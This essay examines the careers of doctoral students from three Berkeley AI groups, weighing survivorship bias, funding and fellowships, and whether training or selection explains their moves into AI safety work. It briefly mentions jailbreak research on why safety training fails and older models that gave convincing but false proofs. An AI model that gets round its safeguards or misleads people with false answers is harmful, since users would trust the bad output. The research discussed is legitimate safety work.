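
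The scale of Anthropic's business was more a reason for the work than a source of data, since both papers used simulated users. But Jones was close to the people who could apply the results. When Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team in 2025, it named him as a member and said the team would work closely with the staff who build protections into its products. He has also co-written several papers on how people get past models' safeguards.

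Outsiders know little about what Anthropic stops its researchers from publishing, and the assurances it gave Carlini may not extend to Jones. The 2026 paper shows the company will publish embarrassing answers from its own models. But other researchers can't repeat the forecasting tests on versions of Claude they can't use, and neither paper contains a forecast for a real release. If Anthropic makes such forecasts, they would be the most useful results of this work to regulators and the public, and probably the hardest for the company to publish.

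## Where the other students went

Hendrycks, Burns, Carlini and Jones are easy to find because each did something that people outside Berkeley noticed. We would need to know what happened to the students who haven't been profiled to learn how often a doctorate in these groups leads to a career like theirs.

Any judgement that leaves out the other students is open to survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that came through some process and stayed visible, without counting the rest. Four former students in important safety jobs would be a remarkable record for a professor who had advised ten, but only 5% of the total for one who had advised eighty. The four biographies would be identical in both cases, so studying them more closely would not help us tell the two professors apart.

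The same bias distorts explanations of success. Hendrycks led large student teams and then founded an organisation, and the teams may explain his success. But students who led equally large teams without success would not have profiles in the Boston Globe, and we can't judge how much leading a large team helps unless we know how many of them there were.

### Eight students on the public record

The table lists eight doctoral students of the three groups. The last column goes by a person's team and publications where these are known.

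| Student | Advisers | Doctoral research | First job | Latest dated job | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Wagner | Attacks on machine learning (2018) | Google Brain (2018) | Anthropic (June 2026) | Safety |
| Dan Hendrycks | Song, Steinhardt | Robustness and benchmarks (2022) | CAIS (2022) | Executive director of CAIS (June 2026) | Safety |
| Alexander Wei | Steinhardt, Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan | Learning theory, markets and jailbreaks (2023) | OpenAI (by July 2025) | OpenAI, reasoning research (June 2026) | Capabilities |
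| Collin Burns | Steinhardt, Dan Klein | Knowledge inside language models (no degree confirmed) | OpenAI (by December 2023) | Anthropic (December 2024), then briefly the choice to direct CAISI (April 2026) | Unclear |
| Erik Jones | Steinhardt | Auditing language models (no degree confirmed) | Anthropic (by February 2025) | Anthropic, safeguards research (2025) | Evaluation |
| Eric Wallace | Song, Klein | Security of language models | OpenAI | Co-leader of OpenAI's Alignment Training team (undated) | Safety and capabilities |
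| Alexander Pan | Steinhardt | Misalignment in AI agents (2026) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Unclear |
| Julien Piet | Wagner, Vern Paxson | Using AI to detect misuse of internet systems (2026) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Unclear |

Percentages for the three groups would be unreliable if calculated from these eight people. Song has taught at Berkeley since 2007, yet only two of the eight were her students, so the full list must be much longer. The omissions are also unlikely to be random. The table includes no professors and nobody who left research altogether, probably because people interested in AI safety are less likely to notice them.

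Even some of the people in the table are hard to classify. Carlini, Hendrycks and Jones clearly do safety or evaluation work. Wallace works on making OpenAI's models safer, more robust and more private, but the team he co-leads covers capabilities as well as safety and alignment. Burns had a long record of alignment research before he joined Anthropic, but little is known about his work there. The total ranges from three to five, depending on whether we count Wallace and Burns as safety researchers.

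A longer table would also have to account for former students who could not be found. If someone traced 20 former students, found 12 of them in safety jobs, and could not find another 10, the share among those traced would be 60%. The true share could be anything from 40%, if none of the missing ten worked on safety, to 73%, if all of them did. It would probably be closer to 40%, because researchers at well-known labs usually keep a public page, while people who went to work at a bank often don't.

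Lists of co-authors don't reliably show who was a student either. ML Anthology lists a 2026 paper by Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt on training language models to describe a model's internal activations in ordinary words. Chen had been an assistant professor at Berkeley and later left to join OpenAI, but a reader who saw only the names could easily take him for another of Steinhardt's students.

Berkeley's 2026 thesis list is a better guide in one respect, because it includes people whether or not anyone has heard of them. Pan's is the only title in *Ph.D. Dissertations* that mentions misalignment, but at least six theses from other advisers deal with neighbouring problems:

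- the safe use of deep learning in robot navigation
- the robustness of neural networks that control machines
- image models that meet unfamiliar data
- the interpretation and control of generative models
- the security of generative AI
- the diagnosis of a model's behaviour

Titles are weak evidence, and the list doesn't include jobs. Still, a Berkeley student who wanted to study how AI systems fail had many advisers to choose from in 2026, and Steinhardt, Song and Wagner supervised only a small part of that work.

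### Alexander Wei's move to reasoning research

Alexander Wei seems to be the clearest case of a student leaving safety for capabilities research. At Berkeley he co-wrote a well-known paper on why safety training fails to stop people from getting harmful answers from chatbots. Two years later he led the OpenAI project whose model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students.

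Safety was only part of Wei's work as a student, though. His 2022 fellowship biography, Meta's *Alexander Wei*, doesn't mention it. He gave his interests as algorithms, economics and machine learning, and named Haghtalab, Jordan and Steinhardt as his advisers. The prizes he listed were for a paper at an algorithms conference and for work on auctions and market design.

His thesis, *Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments*, which DBLP dates to 2023, covers a similarly wide range of topics. It contains four studies. One is about a platform that has to match its users with each other while still learning what they want, and another is the work on jailbreaks. The other two use the mathematics of large random matrices to explain how models with a huge number of adjustable parameters can still make good predictions on new data. From the whole thesis, Wei seems more like a theorist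 who had taken an interest in safety than the safety researcher that the jailbreak paper alone would suggest.

He had also worked on making AI systems more capable. Before joining OpenAI, he was on the team behind CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. His safety work continued for a while after the thesis. In 2024 he, Wallace, Steinhardt and three others published a paper on how hard it is to protect a model when outsiders can train it further, though they may have done the research earlier.

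In a June 2026 episode of the OpenAI Podcast, *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, Wei recalled how he came to work on reasoning. (An unofficial transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the context makes it clear that this is Wei.) Near the end of his doctorate, he became excited about giving models more computing power while they answer a question. Models at the time replied immediately, with no chance to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. He experimented with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which anyone could pay to use, and got no interesting results. He joined a team at OpenAI that was trying something similar.

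He said he was drawn to reasoning because models obviously couldn't do it. In late 2023 and early 2024, they were still struggling with grade-school mathematics. This is a capabilities researcher's motive, and he didn't present it as anything else.

### The olympiad project

In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Noam Brown, who had also worked on CICERO, asked him when a model would win olympiad gold. Wei thought 2025 very unlikely. According to Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the ideas came together about six months before the interview, and the final push for the contest took a couple of months. The core team was Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, but Brown said the work was "mostly Alex". Wei had been developing the technique for some time while many colleagues doubted it. About two months before the contest, one of those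 colleagues told Brown that he would have taken two-to-one odds against the model.

The main difficulty was training. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for good answers so that it produces more of them. This is simple when the answer is a number that the program can check. An olympiad answer is a proof that may run to several pages and be right in outline but wrong in one step. Wei's technique made progress on tasks like this, where results can't be verified quickly. The team also let the model work for hours instead of minutes and ran many lines of reasoning in parallel. They did not publish the details.

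In July 2025 the model attempted the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet or other tools. It solved five and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Of the 630 human contestants, 26 did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and Google DeepMind's system got the same score. OpenAI had hired three former medallists to mark each proof, and they agreed on every one. The company chose these markers itself, but it also posted the proofs online for anyone to check.

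Wei told Scientific American that the project aimed to build general-purpose AI, with methods that also work outside mathematics. He considered mathematics a good test because people can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, which they can't do for a poem. Hsu added that OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence, and that everything in the project had to be useful for that.

Some evidence supports the claim of generality. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI's Jerry Tworek, the model had received very little training specific to the olympiad. Tworek also said the same reinforcement learning system was behind ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI announced the same week. These are the company's own statements about unpublished methods, but they fit what happened next.

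In the Sequoia interview, Wei used human working time to describe how far models still had to go. Olympiad problems take brilliant students about an hour and a half each, while a piece of research might take the same people 1,500 hours. Less than a year later, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that a square grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found substantially better ones. OpenAI said that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and that the model was again general-purpose. Wei discussed the result on the podcast as a member of the reasoning team, though two of his colleagues had put the question to the model.

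### Whether the line between safety and capabilities holds

Judging by Wei's own account, the olympiad project's main aim was clearly to advance AI capabilities. But two parts of it come close to subjects that safety researchers care about.

The model failed to solve only the sixth problem. After extensive computation it gave no answer, where earlier models would often have produced a convincing but false proof. Wei thought this was important. He told Scientific American that he would love models to admit ignorance on everyday questions too, so that he didn't have to check every answer. Hendrycks and his co-authors had included a very similar goal under monitoring in their 2021 plan for safety research.

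A single unanswered problem is weak evidence, and Brown claimed only that the model admitted ignorance "at least more frequently". The improvement seems to have come with better reasoning in general. The Center for AI Safety avoids research whose safety benefits come only from such general improvements, so by its standard the unanswered problem would not make this a safety project.

The other, more interesting overlap is with the supervision problem that Burns studied at OpenAI. Brown and Hsu both said they couldn't grade the model's proofs themselves, which is a mild form of that problem and is why the company needed medallists. A good method of rewarding answers that are hard to verify could help developers train a model to be honest or careful, since those qualities are also hard to verify. It could equally help them train a model to write more persuasive advertisements. While the method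 is unpublished, safety researchers outside OpenAI can't find out how useful it would be to them.

So the line between safety and capabilities work holds for the project, judged by its aim, but less well for Wei. His jailbreak study was safety work and his olympiad model was capabilities work, and he seems to have approached both as an able theorist looking for a hard and timely problem. A table that puts each person in one category has to list him as a loss to safety, which overstates the change because he was never wholly in the field.

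Neither of the colleagues Wei has since gathered, Hongxun Wu and Lijie Chen, came from a safety group. Both appeared with him on the podcast. Wu wrote his 2026 Berkeley thesis, under two theorists, on computation with very little memory. He recalled that when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, he told his adviser that nothing now stood in the way of models solving mathematical problems. The adviser smiled, and Wu thinks he already knew he was about to lose a student. Chen said the olympiad result had made him rethink his career as a professor. He talked to Wei in October 2025 and then joined OpenAI. OpenAI's reasoning work attracted Berkeley's theorists generally, and Wei happened to be one who had written about jailbreaks.

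The destination still matters. One of the three guests said that researchers were beginning to use AI to build AI faster. The Decoder has reported that OpenAI researchers also see mathematics as a step towards an "automated researcher" that could work alone on long problems. People who fear that AI is advancing too quickly to be made safe would count general reasoning research among the work most likely to speed it up.

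### Graduates of other groups

Danqi Chen's language group at Princeton declares no safety mission, so where its students go helps show whether the Berkeley students are unusual. In *Lab*, Chen lists six people who completed doctorates between 2024 and 2026. All six now work at companies, two at Meta and one each at OpenAI, Apple, Engram and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. One of the two at Meta went first to xAI, and a current student is on leave at Anthropic.

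The Stanford IRIS Lab, a robotics group, has a similar record. The first ten doctoral alumni listed on its *Lab Members* page all went to companies, five of them to Google, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Capable machine learning graduates can apparently expect an offer from an AI company whatever their thesis was about. Burns, Jones, Wallace and Wei all going to OpenAI or Anthropic therefore needs no special explanation, and it is not evidence that their advisers had prepared them for safety work.

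Sponsorship doesn't offer a simple explanation either. Chen thanks Apple, Bloomberg, Google, IBM and JP Morgan for supporting four of the six while they were students, and none of the four now works for a company that supported them.

These pages list employers but not teams, so they don't show what anyone works on. On a page like Chen's, Wei and Wallace would both appear as "now at OpenAI", although one works on reasoning and the other on alignment. Dan Friedman, the graduate now at Apple, wrote his Princeton thesis on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Many people count this as safety research. Some of the others may well be doing safety work too.

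Such pages have their own survivorship bias. Chen's alumni section lists only students who finished, so a page like it would omit Burns if he did leave Berkeley without a degree. Two of the six Princeton graduates, now at Meta and OpenAI, are due to become assistant professors, so a count made this year would put them in industry even though they may be in academia within a few years.

The closest comparison is with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's AI safety centre at Berkeley. It lists the jobs of 15 former doctoral students, or 14 excluding Hendrycks.

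| Kind of work | Former doctoral students of the centre |
|---|---|
| Safety | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit), Daniel Filan (MATS), Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI) |
| Evaluation | Lawrence Chan (METR, which tests frontier models) |
| Academia | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernandez Fisac (Princeton) |
| AI company, team unclear | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins (OpenAI) |
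| Other | Smitha Milli (Meta, on the social effects of AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise, a self-driving car company), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

Six of the 14 (43%) clearly work on safety or evaluation. If Dennis and Watkins turn out to as well, the share rises to 57%. Including the three professors, who all worked on the safety of robots or on giving machines the right goals, brings it to 79%. All three figures are defensible, so anyone quoting one should say how they counted the professors. Some of the entries are also several years old; in one, Hadfield-Menell is still due to start at MIT in July 2021.

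The centre's alumni ended up in similar jobs to the four well-known students from the other groups. Gleave founded a safety nonprofit, as Hendrycks did, and Toyer works on model safety at a frontier lab. Berkeley students could have such careers without Steinhardt, Song or Wagner as an adviser.

The comparison can't show whether either set of advisers made a difference, because the centre's stated purpose is to make AI safe and it attracts people who want to do that. Shah began his doctorate working on programs that write other programs, and moved to the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. His later job at Google DeepMind is partly a result of that decision, regardless of what he learned from Russell's group.

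The two groups also overlap too much for one to serve as a control for the other. Steinhardt and Song are both affiliates of the centre, and the centre counts Hendrycks among its former students.

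## How the students were advised, paired and funded

An essay by Steinhardt, the students' papers and grant announcements partly show how the students worked and who paid them. The jobs the students later took don't show what their advisers contributed. It is even harder to credit the advisers because funders picked several of these students for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, and picked Burns before he had started at Berkeley.

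### Starting with the part most likely to fail

Steinhardt joined Berkeley in 2019. His December 2018 essay, *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, explains how he organises his research. He had made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, although he said other changes had helped too.

When a research project has several parts that must all work, Steinhardt advises starting with the one most likely to fail per unit of time. If a researcher does the easy parts first and the hard part then proves impossible, the time spent on the easy parts is mostly wasted. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because a task may seem hard only because it takes a long time.

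Suppose a project has two steps. Step A takes 10 days and succeeds 90% of the time, while step B takes 2 days and succeeds 50% of the time. The researcher learns at the end of each step whether it has worked, and gives up if it hasn't. With A first, the researcher always spends 10 days on A and has a 90% chance of going on to B, so the expected time is

10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days.

With B first, it is

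2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days.

If the steps are independent, the project has a 45% chance of success in either order. But a researcher who starts with B finds out sooner if the project will fail, and has nearly five more days on average to spend on another idea.

Comparing every possible order takes too long when there are many steps, so Steinhardt suggested giving each step a failure rate,

failure rate = −ln(p) ÷ T,

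where p is the chance of success and T is the time the step takes. Step A has a rate of about 0.01 per day and step B about 0.35, so B should clearly go first. The formula assumes that a problem is equally likely to appear at any point during a step, not only at the end. This can matter when the choice is close. One of Steinhardt's examples compares a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time with a four-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end, the short task should go first, but the formula narrowly favours the long one. Steinhardt thought neither assumption was quite right, and he warned that real estimates of success would be rough.

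He expected a larger gain from checking every part quickly before doing any of them in full. For example, a researcher who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before spending weeks preparing the rest. Someone building a system with one difficult component can first test a version that has access to the answers. Its score is a ceiling on what the finished system could reach, and if that is low, there is little point in building the real component. A simple existing method gives a baseline that the new system should beat.

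Burns's two best-known papers both use ceilings and baselines, but that is only weak evidence that Steinhardt taught his students the method, because such comparisons are common in machine learning. The essay is about Steinhardt's own work, and he wrote it before he had any Berkeley students.

Steinhardt also wrote that he tries harder and earlier than others he knows to show that his ideas can't work. Carlini has a similar habit with defences against attack, but he learned it under Wagner and finished his doctorate before Steinhardt arrived. A student could have learned this habit in either statistics or security.

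Nothing in the essay is specific to safety. Its rules would also help someone make a chatbot more capable, so they could explain why a student got results quickly but not why the student chose to work on safety.

### Advisers, co-authors and contacts

Several of these students had co-advisers from different fields. Steinhardt, who works on statistics, and Song, who works on security, advised Hendrycks. Steinhardt also advised Burns, with Klein, who works on language. Song and Klein advised Wallace.

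Steinhardt's group was broader than the careers of its best-known members suggest. Two more of his students, who are not among the eight in the table of outcomes, worked on topics that are not mainly about catastrophes. Frances Ding, whom Open Philanthropy listed in 2020 as a student of Steinhardt and Moritz Hardt, wanted machine-learning systems to be reliable and to have fair social effects. Meena Jagadeesan had three advisers in 2021, Hardt, Michael Jordan and Steinhardt, according to Open Philanthropy. She studied the incentives that automated decisions create, which matter when people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm.

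Co-advising lets a student bring the methods of one field to the problems of another. Hendrycks's work on robustness, for example, drew on both statistics and security. A second adviser may also provide another source of funding and another recommendation letter. Co-advising probably shaped particular papers more than it determined careers, since over a third of the theses on Berkeley's 2026 list have two advisers, and Pan, who wrote about misaligned AI, had only one.

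The students' papers also suggest that they were trained in quite different ways. Carlini and Wagner wrote their 2016 attack paper by themselves, while Hendrycks led large teams. Carlini later chose a technical job over one advising others, and Hendrycks founded an organisation. The two advisers may have encouraged these habits, or each student may have already preferred to work that way.

Undergraduates helped write some of the groups' papers, including MMLU. This work trained them and also helped professors choose doctoral students. Burns, for example, had worked on MMLU before Steinhardt became his adviser. A professor who has written a paper with an applicant knows much more about them than a transcript shows. If such students later do well, some of the credit belongs to the professor's judgement in picking them.

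The groups also made much of their work public. Steinhardt linked to code for five of his papers on his old Stanford page, and his students released MMLU and MATH. Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021), the introduction to a podcast interview, described the MMLU paper as a measurement tool and listed robustness and alignment among his interests. Anyone can judge a public benchmark without knowing its authors, which helps students who have few contacts. Prospective students can also learn from it what a group cares about.

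Some of the professors had useful contacts. Steinhardt consulted part-time for Open Philanthropy during his doctorate, then planned to spend time at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI before starting at Berkeley. According to the Hertz Foundation, he was still a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy as an assistant professor. Dragan, who wrote two papers with Jones and Steinhardt, has been both a Berkeley professor and director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

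An adviser with this experience can tell students which problems a lab or funder takes seriously and introduce them to people there. These conversations rarely leave a public record, so their effect is hard to judge.

### The grants to professors

Berkeley students usually depend on their advisers' grants, so these grants affect how many students can join a group and what they work on. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,450,016 for a four-year project led by Dragan and Sergey Levine, with four graduate students. The professors would each spend about a fifth of their time studying how robots misbehave when people give them the wrong objective. One of Open Philanthropy's aims, according to its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, was to encourage leading researchers to work on safety "in order to build a pipeline for young researchers".

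Steinhardt received his grant during his first year on the faculty. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates it to December 2019 and gives the amount as $1,111,000 over three years. (Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants.) The money was for students to work on robustness, how machines can learn human values, and how to combine different people's preferences.

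The grant came to about $370,000 a year, close to the robot project's $363,000. If the costs were similar, it could have paid for about four students at a time. Without it, a new professor might have had to turn some of them away. This is a good reason to think the grant affected the size of the group, even if it didn't change anyone's interests.

Open Philanthropy reports that it also recommended $330,000 over three years for Song's research on adversarial robustness, and that a grant of $87,829 supported Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral work on the same subject. Raghunathan had already written papers on it with Steinhardt at Stanford.

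Steinhardt had a history with Open Philanthropy, so it knew his work well when it funded him. That probably helped it judge how he would use the money. But an equally good professor without that connection might have waited longer for a first large grant. Some of the apparent effect of Steinhardt's advising may therefore be due to his having money early.

### The fellowships for students

A fellowship pays the student directly, so the student can work on a topic that no professor's grant covers. It also makes the student cheaper for an adviser to accept. The Open Phil AI Fellowship, for example, offered a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and another $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, according to its call for applications (Bergal, 2021). The support lasted up to five years and could be renewed.

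The fellowship was also very hard to get. Open Philanthropy chose eight of more than 175 applicants in 2019, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, and ten of more than 380 in 2020. In 2021 there were 397 applicants. Open Philanthropy's announcement that year lists a total of about $1 million for four fellows but describes five. Good Ventures reports about $1.3 million for five, which better fits the number of people described.

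The judges looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning. They also wanted applicants who were interested in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. This selection took place years before the students took their later jobs.

Hendrycks, Ding, Burns and Jagadeesan, four of the 15 fellows chosen in 2020 and 2021, were at Berkeley or about to start there, and all were Steinhardt's students at some point. When Open Philanthropy picked Burns, it described him as an incoming student who wanted to make AI more trustworthy and aligned with human values, especially by using language to interpret and control models. He therefore had that interest before he began his doctoral study with Steinhardt and Klein. He had probably been at Berkeley for little more than two years when his OpenAI paper came out in December 2023.

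The Future of Life Institute supported Jones and Pan through the 2022 class of its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship. The fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, plus the same stipend and research allowance as the Open Philanthropy award. According to Open Philanthropy, the two funders split the cost of five fellows equally in 2022.

Students funded by the institute are less free to change subject, because the money is for research on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Making AI systems more competent in general qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce that risk. Preventing smaller accidents, such as car crashes, doesn't qualify on its own.

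In *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the Future of Life Institute now also asks fellows to acknowledge its view that it is harmful to work, even on a safety team, for a company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Fellows who take a job at such a company within two years of the fellowship must give half their pay, including stock options and bonuses, to charity.

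This condition may not have applied to the class of 2022, so Jones may not have agreed to it before he joined Anthropic. But the institute that supported his doctorate would now count a move like his as a loss. Whether these careers are a success for AI safety depends partly on whether that judgement is right.

The National Science Foundation gives Graduate Research Fellowships to students across science and engineering, funding three years of study within a five-year period. In 2026 it offered fellowships to 2,500 of nearly 14,000 applicants, or about 18%. Each fellow receives a stipend of $37,000 a year and the university receives another $16,000, according to UConn Today's *Past and Present UConn Students Earn NSF Graduate Research Fellowships*. A fellow can pursue safety research without persuading a specialist funder that it matters, but needs other money for the remaining years of a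 Berkeley doctorate.

| Support | Main terms | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy grant to Levine and Dragan (October 2017) | $1,450,016 over four years | Original term over |
| Open Philanthropy grant to Steinhardt (December 2019) | $1,111,000 over three years | Original term over |
| Open Philanthropy grant to Song (date not confirmed) | $330,000 over three years | Not confirmed |
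| Open Phil AI Fellowship (2018 to 2022) | $40,000 a year, tuition and $10,000 for costs, for up to five years | No class after 2022 in the list published by Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Life Institute fellowship (since 2021) | $40,000 a year and tuition for five years, plus $10,000 for costs | No applications in autumn 2026 |
| NSF fellowship (since 1952) | $37,000 a year for three years | Open |

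The fellowship that paid Hendrycks and Burns seems to have ended, and the one that paid Jones and Pan is paused while the Future of Life Institute reconsiders it, with no return date. A new student can still apply for a grant towards a doctorate from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *Career development and transition funding* offers case-by-case support to people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. It is mainly for applicants who can't get enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding would restrict their research or require them to teach. A grant could free a student much as the old fellowship did, though without a class of fellows chosen together.

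### Training or selection

The claim that Berkeley training produced these careers rests on four premises:

1. The groups taught students something they would not have learned from other good advisers.
2. What they learned changed the problems they worked on, or how well they solved them.
3. Employers and funders in AI safety rewarded the resulting work.
4. Without that training, most of these students would not have had similar careers.

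There is good evidence that employers rewarded the students' work. Leike offered Burns a job because of his Berkeley paper, and Hendrycks said his graduate research had helped him become xAI's safety adviser. Jones still looks for the kind of failures he studied as a student. The training plausibly improved their research too. Wagner and Carlini worked out their attacks together, and Carlini has used the same way of thinking ever since.

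It is harder to show that these students needed these particular advisers. Ethan Perez won the Open Philanthropy fellowship in the same year as Hendrycks, but he was at New York University. According to Open Philanthropy's announcement, he wanted to develop learning methods that could answer questions people cannot, which is close to the problem Burns took up later. Perez also later joined Anthropic, where he co-wrote the paper on rare failures with Jones. This is only one case, but it shows that a student could reach a similar problem and the same employer without Steinhardt, Song or Wagner.

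Selection could produce an impressive record even if the advisers had no effect. In a hypothetical case, 60% of students who arrive wanting to work on AI safety end up doing so, whichever group they join, compared with 10% of other students. A group of ten with eight interested students would then produce five safety researchers on average, while a group of ten with two would produce two. The first adviser would seem much better at training safety researchers, but the difference would come entirely from which students joined.

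Hendrycks had the clearest prior motivation, having committed himself to AI safety before he came to Berkeley. His advisers can't have given him that goal, though they may have helped him pursue it on a larger scale. Jones had begun his robustness research elsewhere, and Burns had described his interest in alignment before he arrived.

Carlini's case is almost the reverse, because he came to Berkeley interested in security, not in the dangers of AI. So at least one of the four moved into safety work without a prior commitment to it, and his training under Wagner was a large part of how he got there. But he too arrived with a suitable interest, in breaking ciphers. Training in security may only make experts of people who already like breaking things.

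Selection and training may both play a part. A student may choose a group because of an existing interest, which the group may then strengthen or make more useful. Fellowship applications aren't perfect evidence of motivation, since applicants knew what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. Still, selection seems to better explain why Hendrycks, Burns and Jones worked on safety. Training explains more of how Carlini works, and the research Burns did at Berkeley clearly helped him get his first job.

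### Timing and location

The students also finished at a good time, since a Berkeley student with the same training would have found far fewer jobs in AI safety in 2018 than in 2023. When Carlini graduated in 2018, Anthropic did not exist. CAIS opened in 2022, and OpenAI's superalignment team and the government body that became CAISI both started in 2023. AI companies also competed hard for researchers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

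The timing of the hiring boom explains the students' jobs better than it explains their interest in safety. Open Philanthropy chose Hendrycks in 2020 and Burns in 2021, well before the boom. Student interest was already growing, as the number of applicants for its fellowship had more than doubled between 2019 and 2020. The boom gave interested students more places to work, and it may have led Burns to leave Berkeley earlier than he otherwise would have.

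Berkeley is also close to many of the employers. OpenAI, Anthropic and CAIS are across the bay in San Francisco, as Open Philanthropy was. A Berkeley student can meet people from these organisations without planning a trip, and can take a job without moving far. Of the 26 fellows that Open Philanthropy announced from 2020 to 2022, 16 were at two Bay Area universities, eight at Berkeley and eight at Stanford.

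But Berkeley and Stanford also have two of the strongest computer science departments in the world, and would have attracted many of the best applicants wherever they were. Danqi Chen's students at Princeton, across the country, all went to companies too. Proximity may help a student find a particular employer, but it doesn't seem necessary for getting a job at an AI company.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

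Open Philanthropy received more than 950 applications for 23 places on its fellowship between 2019 and 2021, so many good applicants must have narrowly missed out. They had probably expressed much the same interest in AI's long-term effects as the fellows. Comparing the two groups' careers would help to measure the fellowship's effect. If their careers are now similar, the fellowship changed little, although some of the unsuccessful applicants will have found comparable funding elsewhere.

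The effect of an adviser is harder to isolate. The best comparison would be with students whom these groups turned away only because there was no money that year. They would be similar to the students who joined in interest and ability, but would have had different training. Berkeley could also follow applicants it admitted who went to another university, though some of them will have chosen it for reasons that also affected their careers.

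Applications to the doctoral programme would help to show when each student became interested in safety. If most of the students who later worked on safety had mentioned it in their applications, that would suggest the move into safety was due more to who joined the programme than to the advisers' influence. The advisers' influence would be the more likely explanation if many had applied to work on ordinary statistics or security and changed direction after joining, particularly if fewer students in neighbouring groups did so at the same time.

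Song's group has existed long enough that its graduates from before and after 2022 can be compared. A sudden rise after 2022 in the share who took safety jobs would suggest that the job market influenced their choice. But Song's own research moved towards AI over the same years, so the comparison would have to be limited to students who had worked on similar topics.

Someone could test the effect of location by tracing the ten fellows from the 2020 to 2022 classes who were not at Berkeley or Stanford and comparing them with the other 16. Open Philanthropy chose all 26 by the same published criteria, which removes some of the differences in motivation between the groups. But the groups are so small that even a 20-percentage-point gap could easily be due to chance, so a convincing answer would require several more classes or a similar record from another funder.

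## What universities and funders can learn from these careers

Funders have to decide whether to support university groups before anyone knows how much of the groups' results come from training students and how much from selecting them. Hendrycks, Burns and Jones were all interested in this kind of work before they reached Berkeley, which weakens the argument that the groups turn ordinary students into safety researchers. A group may still be worth funding for the research its students publish, or because it makes interested students better at the work.

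### The case for funding university groups

A doctorate gives a student several years to get very good at something difficult. Carlini spent much of his doctorate learning to break defences that other researchers trusted, and he still tests models the same way. He probably could not have learned this in a summer.

Some of the best-known student work came early in the degree. Within about two years of starting, Hendrycks had published MMLU and Burns had written the paper that got him hired. Both were exceptional students, but their cases suggest that funders can get much of the benefit of supporting a doctoral student before the thesis is finished.

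Open publication is a stronger argument for universities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of bad behaviour such as deception. The agents also had to avoid making a model less capable, and one of the three tests for this was MMLU, which students had compiled six years earlier. The agents began with a survey of published research. In one run without the survey, they achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 29.4% in a run with it. Two runs are weak evidence, but the agents did depend on work that others had published.

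Nonprofits and companies publish too. CAIS released MASK, the honesty benchmark, and Anthropic has released the harness that ran these agents. But Carlini left Google DeepMind partly because getting papers approved there had become harder, whereas a professor can publish without approval from a company that sells products.

Funders also hope that respected professors will make safety a normal subject for other researchers. *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, a donor appeal from Steinhardt's nonprofit Transluce, introduces him as the head of a leading Berkeley group and the designer of MMLU. These credentials may help him raise money, but they don't show whether other academics have changed their minds about safety. A company could also use MMLU without caring about safety.

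Finally, some alumni start institutions, as Hendrycks did with CAIS. Programmes outside universities also produce founders. MATS, a short mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded safety organisations or research teams, including the evaluation group Apollo Research. Hendrycks's co-founder at CAIS, Oliver Zhang, had earlier co-founded MATS, according to the programme's co-director on the podcast Into AI Safety.

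### The case against

The most obvious objection to a doctorate is that it is slow. A student who starts at Berkeley in autumn 2026 and takes the standard 11 semesters will finish at the end of 2031. AI systems change a great deal in much less time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI agent can improve a model that anyone can download. A September 2025 model scored 9.9%, and by August 2026 an agent system built on Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7%. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes both models, but he reports that the benchmark's developers verified the newer score.

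Doctoral students produce research long before they graduate, so a funder does not have to wait five years for results. A funder that mainly wants more independent researchers has to wait longer, because most students need several years before they can lead their own projects.

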